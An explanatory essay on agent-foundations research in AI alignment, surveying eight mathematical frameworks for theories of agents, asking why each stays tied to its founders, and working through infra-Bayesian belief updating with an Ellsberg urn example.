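# Why theories of agency in AI alignment stay tied to their founders

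## What a theory of agents is, and who has proposed one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Most alignment researchers work on existing systems, training and testing language models and studying their inner workings. A smaller group works mainly with mathematics and wants a general theory of agents. Loosely, an agent is anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People are agents in this sense, and a company or a future AI system might be too.

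Since 2016, researchers in and around this group have proposed at least eight frameworks. A framework here is a set of definitions, notation and results meant to describe agents in general, which further work can build on. For most of the eight, the people doing that work are still mainly the inventors.

### What the theory is for

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They doubt that testing alone could justify confidence in such a system, because a strong search process finds solutions its designers never imagined. In their example, engineers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, to design an oscillator. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified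 signals from nearby computers.

So they also ask for a formal understanding, meaning a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why this particular system should solve it. The account can only be given once the system exists, but they think the problem can be stated before then.

Soares and Fallenstein explain the point with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out every possible continuation as a tree and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers could use the concepts of trees and backtracking to explain why a practical shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted concepts like these for general intelligence. They conceded that in many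 fields application came before theory, and claimed only that certain theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), independent researcher Alex Altair instead compares a theory of agents to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church-Turing thesis, which defined what it means to compute something. Altair also notes that people in the area have different goals. Some study what an ideal agent should do, some study which systems count as agents, and some study how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle.

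### Where the standard theory gives out

Economists and statisticians already use a theory of rational agents. In this theory, the agent has a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It also has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and it takes the action with the highest expected score.

The purest version is AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its hypotheses are all the environments a computer program could generate, and a program of length ℓ gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. AIXI is not computable, but under some assumptions one can prove that it does well in every computable environment.

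In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what this picture leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can model the whole game in his head. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. It doesn't cover agents like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change.

Emmy is part of her world, so her choice is one more fact about it, and if she knows herself well she may be able to predict what she will choose. Suppose she is certain that she will not take action A. The expected value of A depends on probabilities such as P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 and therefore undefined. Reasoning by proof instead of by probability does not avoid the difficulty, as the five-and-ten problem shows. In it, an agent that knows its own program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note.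 The program searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10.

If a proof exists of the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", the agent will find it and take the 5. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5.

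*Emmy is smaller than her world.* Bayesian learning rules out hypotheses until the right one stands out. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about her world, so the right one was never among those she considered. Demski and Garrabrant point out that her predictions are still guaranteed not to be much worse than those of the best hypothesis she does hold. But her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and her estimates of quantities such as averages may be arbitrarily bad.

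A related problem arises in mathematics, where a true claim follows logically from any premise. Probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premise. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation.

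*Emmy may change herself.* An agent that rewrites its own program or builds a successor has to judge a reasoner smarter than itself, without being able to work out its every move in advance. It could try to argue that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument, since a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein list this among their open problems as the "Löbian obstacle". Demski and Garrabrant add the worry that an agent made of parts may contain subprocesses that pursue goals of their own.

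Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory of agents can describe an ideal that cannot be run, as AIXI does. They object that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent far bigger than its world. They think an agent inside its world faces different kinds of problems, which a better approximation to AIXI would not solve. They have not proved this judgement, but nearly all the frameworks below start from some version of it.

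### MIRI's agenda and the programmes that followed

The organised search for such a theory began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014) announced the programme, with an overview by Soares and Fallenstein and six supporting papers on topics such as decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and corrigibility (a system's tendency to let people correct it).

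In July 2016 MIRI retitled the overview "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning, and said in *New paper* (2016) that researchers would split their time about evenly between the two. "Agent foundations" has since become the general term for conceptual and mathematical research, done for the sake of alignment, on what agents are and how they reason, choose and change themselves.

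Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they were "uncrowded". They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because an active community was already working on it. They also hoped other researchers would join them. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* page offers the open problems in its packet of papers as a guide for researchers who want to start, and the packet ends with an annotated bibliography.

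Other research programmes developed alongside MIRI's, some with ties to it. Vanessa Kosoy began alignment research around 2016 after a career in software engineering, and was a MIRI research associate when Filan (2021) interviewed her. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she seeks to build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment on computational learning theory, the study of what algorithms can learn and with what resources. John Wentworth has pursued a theory of concepts outside MIRI, recently with David Lorell. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a separate non-profit. Altair began independent research in agent foundations at the start of 2022, at first alone.

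### The main frameworks

| Framework | Originators | First set out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Scott Garrabrant and four MIRI colleagues | 2016 | How sure should one be of a mathematical claim nobody has yet proved or refuted? |
| Cartesian frames | Scott Garrabrant | 2020 | How can one divide a world into agent and environment, and how do agents combine? |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel | 2020 | How can an agent learn when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world? |
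| Finite factored sets | Scott Garrabrant | 2021 | Can data reveal what came before what if nobody has chosen the variables? |
| Shard theory | Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner | 2022 | How do rewards during learning shape what an agent values? |
| Heuristic arguments | Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu | 2022 | Can one make rigorous the reasoning behind good mathematical guesses? |
| Natural latents | John Wentworth and David Lorell | 2025 (paper; posts earlier) | When can one agent's concepts be translated into another's? |
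| Condensation | Sam Eisenstat | 2025 | How should one organise information so that questions are cheap to answer? |

*Logical induction* treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's prices are good if no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit from them. Garrabrant and his co-authors found an algorithm that meets this condition, though they say it is impractical. They also proved that any reasoner who meets the condition has many other properties. For example, it comes to give about 10% to "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for large *n*, provided the digits are hard to predict.

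*Cartesian frames* start from the decision theorist's table, which has the agent's options as rows, the states of the environment as columns and an outcome in each cell. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define maps between such tables and use them to say exactly when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a corporation. Garrabrant had published the full theory in online posts the year before.

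*Finite factored sets* are a response to Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference. Pearl's theory can often infer the order of events from statistics alone, but only once someone has chosen the variables. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts instead with only a finite set of possibilities and considers the ways of writing it as a product of independent factors. A set of four elements has four such factorisations, and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the sequence of these counts, given how simple the idea is, was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and added it.

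*Infra-Bayesianism* lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest open. A belief is a set of probability distributions, or a generalisation of such a set, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. The first posts appeared in August 2020, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* by Diffractor and Vanessa. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) gives Diffractor's name as Alexander Appel.

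The theory of *natural latents* concerns two agents who predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. A natural latent is a hidden variable that makes the parts of a system independent once its value is known, and that an observer can still recover when any one part is missing. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, since every chunk of the gas has the same temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use a stricter version, in which an observer must be able to recover the variable from each part alone. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can count on being able to translate a variable into the other agent's terms exactly when it is a natural latent in this stricter sense.

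*Condensation* has a similar aim. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), describes clerks at an information desk who fetch notebooks to answer visitors' questions. The best arrangement of notebooks is the one that requires them to fetch the least text, and it puts shared knowledge in shared notebooks. Eisenstat proved that people who arrange the same data nearly as well as possible end up with roughly matching concepts.

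*Heuristic arguments* assume that two quantities are independent unless there is information about how they are related, and so estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so if the two numbers are treated as independent, there should be roughly *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs below *N*. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but this estimate has to be revised once we take into account that one number in each pair must be even. They list six properties that a good formal estimator should have and report that no estimator they know of has them all. Strictly, this is a theory of estimation and explanation rather than of agents,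 though they discuss uses in machine learning.

*Shard theory* is the least mathematical of the eight. Pope and Turner propose that a learning system acquires many "shards" rather than a single goal. Each shard is an influence on the system's decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate.

### A field without a paradigm

Altair calls agent foundations "pre-paradigmatic", a word that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It describes a field whose members do not yet agree on problems, methods or what counts as a solution, and may never do so. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as its model for further work, and also for the wider stock of theory, methods and standards its members share. Scientists who share a paradigm can take the foundations for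 granted and work on detailed puzzles, and they broadly agree on what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each build from the ground up. Kuhn's examples include the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as leading experimenters, before Benjamin Franklin's work gave the field a common starting point.

Agent foundations fits the description fairly well. Even the role of experiments is unsettled. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair defends working almost entirely by mathematics and reports never having felt the need to run an experiment. A reader wrote a long and hostile reply. The frameworks also overlap, though each has its own definitions. Natural latents and condensation both concern concepts that different minds would share, and logical induction and heuristic arguments both concern beliefs formed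 before there is a proof.

Kuhn would lead one to expect rival schools, but these are oddly small. The papers and posts that set out the eight frameworks have seventeen authors in total, and Garrabrant's name is on three. This count is only a first hint, because it leaves out anyone who took up a framework later. But Altair, who hopes for as many agent-foundations researchers as there were nuclear physicists or cosmologists, reported in 2023 having no advisors or teammates. MIRI was publishing open problems for newcomers by early 2015. Since then, people have kept inventing frameworks, but few have joined anyone else's.

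## What it means for a framework to depend on its founder

A framework depends on its founder if work on it would nearly stop once the founder stopped. "Founder" can mean a pair or a small team, since several of the eight frameworks were started by more than one person. Founder dependence is harder to judge than the number of authors or papers, because the founder usually hasn't stopped yet. It is also easily confused with other conditions that often accompany it.

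A framework that depends on its founder is not necessarily obscure. People can know it well and discuss it often while only the founder adds to it. The work of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski, may be an example. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency across AI. Someone who raises concerns about embedded agency has learned something from Demski and Garrabrant, but is not continuing their research just by raising them.

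A field can be small without depending on its founder. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the area that includes natural latents has one to ten full-time workers, and names Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. A field of ten can be quite secure if three or four of its members have students and disagree about where to go next. Growing to forty would not make it secure if everyone drew a salary from the founder's institute and worked on questions the founder assigned.

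Work on a framework may also stop for reasons that have little to do with who was doing it. People are right to drop a theory that turns out to be wrong, and if a theory answers its question completely, there may be nothing left to do.

Citation counts can overstate or understate uptake. A paper may cite logical induction as related work without using it, while a doctoral student may extend the theory in a thesis that three people cite. Uptake here means that people whom the originator neither employs nor supervises use or extend the framework. Work on a similar question can also be mistaken for uptake. Shallow Review's list of outputs on natural abstractions includes *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which examines whether different neural networks come to represent the world alike but does not build on natural latents.

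### Four tests

Four tests help to tell whether a framework depends on its founder:

1. Outsiders publish results in it.
2. Someone other than the founder trains newcomers.
3. Outsiders change its definitions.
4. Work continues after the founder leaves.

Only the founder's departure shows directly whether work on a framework would continue. The other three are signs available while the founder is still active, and any of them can mislead. An outsider may prove one theorem for a doctorate and never return to the subject. A course may teach fifty people to understand a framework without any of them going on to work on it.

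The test about definitions is useful, even though constant redefinition could be a sign of confusion, because a founder's first definitions are rarely the best ones for every purpose. When those definitions cause trouble, people who only apply them have to wait for the founder, unlike people who can rewrite them. Shallow Review lists a paper on "factored space models" that is halfway to this kind of independence. It recasts the ideas behind Garrabrant's finite factored sets, and four of its six authors originated none of the eight frameworks. But Garrabrant is one of the other two, so the paper doesn't show whether the four would have done this on their own.

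### How fast a field can grow

The training test matters more than its place in the list suggests, because who can train newcomers determines how a field grows. Suppose each teacher takes *k* newcomers a year and a fraction *s* of them stay in the field, so each teacher adds *r* = *ks* researchers a year. If the founder is the only teacher, the field grows linearly, gaining *rt* researchers in *t* years. If everyone who stays starts teaching the following year, the field's size is multiplied by 1 + *r* each year, and it gains (1 + *r*)^*t* − 1 researchers in *t* years.

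The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Each teacher takes three people a year and keeps one in four, so *r* is 0.75.

| Who teaches | Researchers gained after ten years |
|---|---|
| Only the founder | 7.5 |
| Only the founder, and a tenth of the recruits leave each year | 4.9 |
| The founder and everyone who stays, each after three years of other work | 21 |
| The founder and one in three of those who stay, from the next year | 25 |
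| The founder and everyone who stays, from the next year | 268 |

The last figure is about 36 times the first, though no teacher works harder or chooses better students. It isn't realistic, because by the tenth year there would be 154 teachers, who would need about 460 newcomers between them. But the more modest versions, in which people start to teach late or most never teach, still give about three times as many researchers as the founder alone. If the founder instead took six people a year and kept the same share, the gain would only double, to 15. Feynman diagrams spread through physics largely because early learners taught others.

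If only the founder teaches and a tenth of the recruits leave each year, the field can never have more than 7.5 recruits, because at that size as many leave as join. If some recruits also teach, the field has no such limit, provided that teachers produce new teachers faster than the old ones leave.

The model also shows why the training test is relevant to dependence as well as size. If one recruit in three goes on to teach, the founder is one of about nine teachers after ten years. The field would then lose about a ninth of its training if the founder left, rather than all of it, as it would if the founder taught alone.

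This model leaves out a lot. The share of people who stay depends on whether there are jobs, a good founder may keep a larger share than a pupil would, and the supply of interested newcomers is limited. We can't use the model to work out how large any real framework should have become, but it does make it less surprising that a founder could teach steadily for a decade and still have only a handful of colleagues.

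### When MIRI let its team go

Founders and their backers sometimes leave, and their departures are the nearest thing to an experiment on founder dependence. The evidence is rough because people choose when to leave. If someone leaves because the work has stalled, the field will be stalled afterward whether or not it depended on them.

MIRI's retreat from agent foundations took several years. According to its 2024 strategy update, agent foundations was its focus from 2013, but in 2017 it turned mainly to more engineering-heavy research directions. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this later push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) dates the start of its cutbacks in alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. MIRI kept the Agent Foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022 but, according to a footnote in the update, put no effort into expanding it, so *r* in the growth model was close to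 zero well before anybody left.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and the public had been more receptive to their warnings than they expected. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up and sponsored the team, but both had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. They praised what the team had produced, so they were not rejecting its theories as wrong.

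MIRI, the sponsor, withdrew, but the frameworks' founders stayed in the field. The episode is therefore a good test of whether the frameworks depended on MIRI, but not of whether they depended on their founders.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported having been out of a job for over a month, without new funding. The decision process and then applications had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. Demski still planned mostly to continue, with a focus on "tiling agents", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. Demski had found that secrecy cut off feedback and probably slowed the work down, and so hoped to work more openly than at MIRI, including through research calls that anyone could join. Secrecy must also have made uptake harder, since outsiders could not read the work they might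 have extended.

A commenter on MIRI's announcement, who had been helping the team look for a new home, reported that the team had not settled on a leadership structure or a common agenda, and expected an umbrella organisation for individual researchers in the short term. Another commenter thought that was the right place to start and that nobody should force a common agenda. Working this way may well be the best way to find new ideas, but it also makes each framework likely to stay with the person who thought of it.

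By 2026 the work had clearly survived. Eisenstat published condensation in 2025, after leaving MIRI, and Demski wrote the *Condensation* review partly to popularise it. *Elementary Condensation* tries to explain Eisenstat's forty pages of mathematics, and *A summary of condensation* relates the theory to natural latents. *Research directions in condensation*, the start of a series on how the theory might develop, refers readers to posts by Demski, by Gillen and Chiang, and by Kirchner. This is quick for a theory about a year old, but much of it is distillation, the rewriting of existing research so that others can learn it more easily. Distillation may lead more people to work on a framework, but a framework can have several good explanations while only one person is proving theorems in it.

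Researchers also have more places to meet. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, the conference organiser Iliad invited applications for a five-day meeting of about 35 people in Pittsburgh in March 2026, the third in its series. The topics included logical induction. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at its broader conference on the mathematics of alignment, in Berkeley in August 2026. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* offered promising newcomers a month-long seminar near Prague from late April. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and hopes to add a longer fellowship.

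So agent foundations as a field did not need MIRI to continue, but any single framework might still need its originator. The presence of thirty-five people at a conference doesn't settle this, because they could all be working on one theory or each on their own.

### Two other departures

Paul Christiano's move is closer to a case of a founder leaving. He originated the heuristic arguments framework with Neyman and Xu. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, appointed him its head of AI safety, as MIRI reported in the same newsletter.

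The appointment alone does not show whether the framework depended on Christiano. Further papers by Neyman or Xu would show that work on it could continue without one of its three originators. Better evidence would be results from people who joined the Alignment Research Center later and worked under someone other than an originator, or from mathematicians with no connection to the Center. If output had fallen, the reason might have been that the problem had become harder. The three had left their central problem unsolved, so progress could have slowed even with Christiano there.

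Shard theory raises a different difficulty because it contains little mathematics, which makes it easy to borrow from but makes its uptake hard to test. Its originators, Pope and Turner, later took other jobs. In June 2024 a writer known as r_b posted the essay "Shard Theory - is it true for humans?", so someone else still thought the theory worth checking against human beings. But a researcher can talk about "shards" without committing to any exact claim, and with so few exact definitions, it is hard to tell whether an outsider has changed one. Researchers can also keep using a theory's vocabulary for many years after the research programme ends.

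None of the three departures is a clear case of a sole founder leaving a precise theory. In one, a sponsor left; in another, one of three originators left; and in the third, the framework was too imprecise for some of the tests.

### MIRI's exit as a signal

A founding institution's exit can also harm a framework that didn't need its labour or money, because others may treat the exit as a verdict on the framework. Vanessa Kosoy argued in December 2024 that this had happened with MIRI. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat" on its own agenda, many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. Kosoy thought the pessimism also weakened motivation and made it tempting to reason that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

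Kosoy was well placed to notice such an effect, but she was not neutral. MIRI had paid her for a time, and she said this had made her uncomfortable about criticising it. She also runs her own programme, which would benefit if people thought better of mathematical work. She gave her impression of what many people thought, without a survey or a list of researchers who had turned away.

Some people do reason as she described. One forum commenter wrote that any discussion of less popular approaches to AI safety should give some weight to the judgement of MIRI's leaders. Another agreed that MIRI's own line of work would probably not yield much, but did not think this was true of all agent foundations work and remained hopeful about natural abstractions, among other things.

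MIRI's verdict deserves some weight because its leaders knew the work well and gave up something they had built, which people rarely do lightly. But their main stated reason was a shortage of time, so someone who expects powerful AI later than they do could agree with them on everything else and still want the research to continue. A reader of the MIRI strategy update also estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The reader argued that their lack of success was therefore weak evidence that nobody could succeed.

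Even if interest did fall, MIRI may not have been the cause. Language models improved greatly over the same years, and that alone gave researchers a reason to prefer experiments on real systems. The influence Kosoy describes is plausibly one of several. Her account also suggests a risk of having a single prominent backer. If five independent institutions had supported agent foundations, a loss of confidence at one of them would have looked like one opinion. Kosoy proposed something similar, a community with its own organisations, conferences, training routes and academic laboratories, and perhaps journals.

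### When leading scientists die

Because people choose when to leave, economists have studied scientists who died while still active. A sudden death is unrelated to whether the research was going well, so any later change in the field is easier to attribute to the loss of the person.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang began with 10,349 elite US life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes and similar marks of success. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The average elite scientist had 47 co-authors among medical school faculty. The economists matched each co-author of the 112 with a similar scientist whose own elite collaborator had not died, and compared how the output of the two changed.

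The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall was steeper for those who worked on topics close to the star's. Co-authors whose star was well connected to the government's funding apparatus did not suffer the most, which suggests that the main loss was not a patron. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

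Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came closer to the question here than that study did, because they followed fields rather than people. They took 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, this time including deaths after long illness. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they defined a subfield of articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 matched subfields of eminent scientists who had not died. They left the scientists' own papers out of the counts, so that a fall would not simply reflect the missing author.

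After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, though the true change could be zero. The changes grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by non-collaborators had made up for the collaborators' decline.

Most of the increase came from people who had hardly worked in these subfields before. They took up the central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were unusually successful. Among papers in the top 1% by citations, the increase was about 38%. The newcomers did not publish more overall but had moved from other subjects, which presumably lost the work that these subfields gained.

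The stars were rarely in a position to shut outsiders out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge government grant applications, and only three had edited journals. But the increase in outsiders' papers was about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and only 4% after the deaths of the others. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders avoid a subfield when they would have to challenge an eminent researcher in it. These comparisons are correlations, as they point out, and are weaker evidence than the main result.

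A star's circle could keep newcomers out of the field after the star died. Newcomers entered more slowly where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas or mostly wrote papers with one another, although these differences were not statistically significant. In subfields where more of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, there was no sign that entry by newcomers increased, but there were few such subfields and the estimate is imprecise.

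### What this implies for a small field

The two studies together suggest that a leading scientist can sustain a field and deter outsiders at the same time. Close collaborators gain ideas they could not get elsewhere, while people further away decide to work on something else. A founder can also help a field by knowing which problems are worth attempting and by quickly settling arguments about definitions. The employee who praised MIRI's Agent Foundations team had also concluded that projects there had a chance only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision owned them. But a newcomer may reasonably fear that the founder will solve any good problem first, or will replace the definitions while the newcomer is halfway through a proof.

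These percentages do not apply to theories of agents. A star in cell biology is usually a leading figure in a subject that others founded, and tens of thousands of biologists could enter it. When the star died, a typical subfield in the later study had about 76 articles by other people, 89% of them by non-collaborators. Such fields were never founder-dependent by the standard of the four tests.

If collaborators produce 11% of the work and others produce 89%, a 20.7% fall in the first group's output and an 8.6% rise in the second's give a net gain of roughly 5%, which matches what the economists measured. If those shares were reversed, as they might be for a framework used mostly by the founder's colleagues, the result would be a loss of about 17%, in addition to the loss of the founder's own future writing. The loss could be much larger, since colleagues who rely on the founder for both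 definitions and ideas might stop working on the framework altogether.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other kinds of science. They suggest that fields may change with less friction where people work alone or in very small groups, and mention pure mathematics, where teams are usually much smaller than in the life sciences. If they are right, deterrence should be weaker in agent foundations than in medicine. The number of separate frameworks is consistent with either weak or strong deterrence, since people may start their own because they feel free to or because they would rather not enter someone else's.

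They also see a possible benefit in a founder's control when a field is new. Shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's results, and the prospect of shaping a subject may encourage someone to risk starting it. Agent foundations is new, so its founders' influence may do some good now even if it would be a burden later. The benefit depends on other people sharing the assumptions, so a founder working alone doesn't get it.

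## Notation and hard mathematics: the case of infra-Bayesianism

The simplest explanation for founder dependence is that outsiders can't read the work. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The founder uses hard mathematics and private notation.
2. Able readers therefore give up before they understand the framework.
3. Those readers would have extended the framework if they had understood it.

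If all three are true, better explanations should lead more people to do research in the framework. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a good test case because so many people have tried to explain it, mostly on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, a dated list of posts on the subject, includes at least fifteen attempts to teach the theory from 2021 to 2025.

Judging the first premise takes some of the mathematics.

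### Beliefs that leave things open

A Bayesian learner's best guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. Diffractor and Vanessa wanted guarantees for agents that, like Emmy, are too small to hold a complete hypothesis about their world.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) illustrates infra-Bayesianism's partial hypotheses with a household robot. Fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles. The robot can at best describe the people in the house with a set of probability distributions, and people may act according to a different one each time.

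The simplest belief of this type is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so that there is always a worst case. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because the average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. If Ψ is a credal set and *f* is the payoff from some action, the agent values the action at

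E_Ψ[*f*] = the minimum of E_μ[*f*] over all distributions μ in Ψ

and takes the action with the highest value.

An agent usually starts with many such hypotheses and must learn which are true. Appel and Kosoy compare its total reward over *T* rounds with *T* times the best reward per round that a true hypothesis would have let it guarantee. The agent's regret is the shortfall in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the agent eventually does about as well per round as if it had known the hypothesis from the start, without ever needing a complete description of its world.

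### An urn with ninety balls

None of this is much harder than a first course in probability. The difficulty starts when the agent learns something, as Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and the agent does not know how many of the 60 are black. According to *Balls in Urns*, most people who have to bet on red or black choose red.

Now suppose that yellow wins under either bet, so the agent chooses between "win on black or yellow" and "win on red or yellow", for a prize of 1. Let *n* be the number of black balls, which can be anything from 0 to 60.

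| Bet | Chance of winning before the draw | Worst case | Chance of winning after "not yellow", each distribution updated separately | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 60/90 | 2/3 | *n*/(30 + *n*) | 0, if *n* = 0 |
| Red or yellow | (90 − *n*)/90 | 1/3, if *n* = 60 | 30/(30 + *n*) | 1/3, if *n* = 60 |

Before the draw, the agent should plan to bet on black, which guarantees 2/3, while red guarantees only 1/3. Then someone draws a ball and announces only that it isn't yellow. If the agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule and looks at the worst case again, red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees nothing. So it switches to red, even though its plan already took this possible announcement into account.

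The reason is that the new worst case for black is the urn with no black balls. That urn has 60 yellow balls, so the original plan would have won there two times out of three. An agent that updates each distribution separately no longer takes this into account.

To avoid the reversal, the agent has to keep the payoff from the branch that the news has excluded. For each possible urn, before any rescaling, it adds the chance that the ball was yellow, in which case it would have won, to the chance that the ball has the colour it bets on. Black is then worth *n*/90 + (60 − *n*)/90 = 2/3, whatever *n* is. Red is worth 30/90 + (60 − *n*)/90, which falls to 1/3 when *n* is 60. These are the values from before the draw, so the agent sticks to its plan.

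In the general theory, each member of the set is therefore a pair (*m*, *c*). Here *m* is like a probability distribution except that its weights need not add up to 1, and *c* is a payoff that events have already settled. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update compactly. When the agent observes an event *L*, and *g* is the payoff it was expecting,

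(*m*, *c*) becomes (*m* restricted to *L*, *c* + the expected value of *g* outside *L*).

The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. The set for the urn needs no rescaling because the smallest possible *c* is 0, and the weights and *c* add up to 1 for every *n*.

If yellow pays nothing, then *c* is 0 for every urn, and the agent prefers red both before and after the news. So under this rule, an agent that hears "not yellow" bets on black or on red depending on what yellow would have paid, even though it knows the ball isn't yellow. Many people object that only outcomes that are still possible should matter, a principle economists call consequentialism.

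Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested a version of the urn on 90 people in Mannheim and analysed the choices of 84. Of the 46 who preferred known odds, 35 dropped their plan after the news, consistent with consequentialism, and only 6 kept to it, as an infra-Bayesian agent would. A reader who finds the infra-Bayesian update strange, in any notation, is therefore in the majority.

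### An update rule from 1993

Economists had worked on this problem long before 2020. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a family of update rules in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), and Pires summarises these rules in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002). The agent fixes some payoff *h* for the excluded event and compares its options as if each gave *h* there. If *h* is what the plan would have given, the reversal disappears. One of infra-Bayesianism's originators credited the 1993 paper with the correct rule, and described their own main contribution as combining ambiguous beliefs with reinforcement learning theory (the study of agents that learn from rewards).

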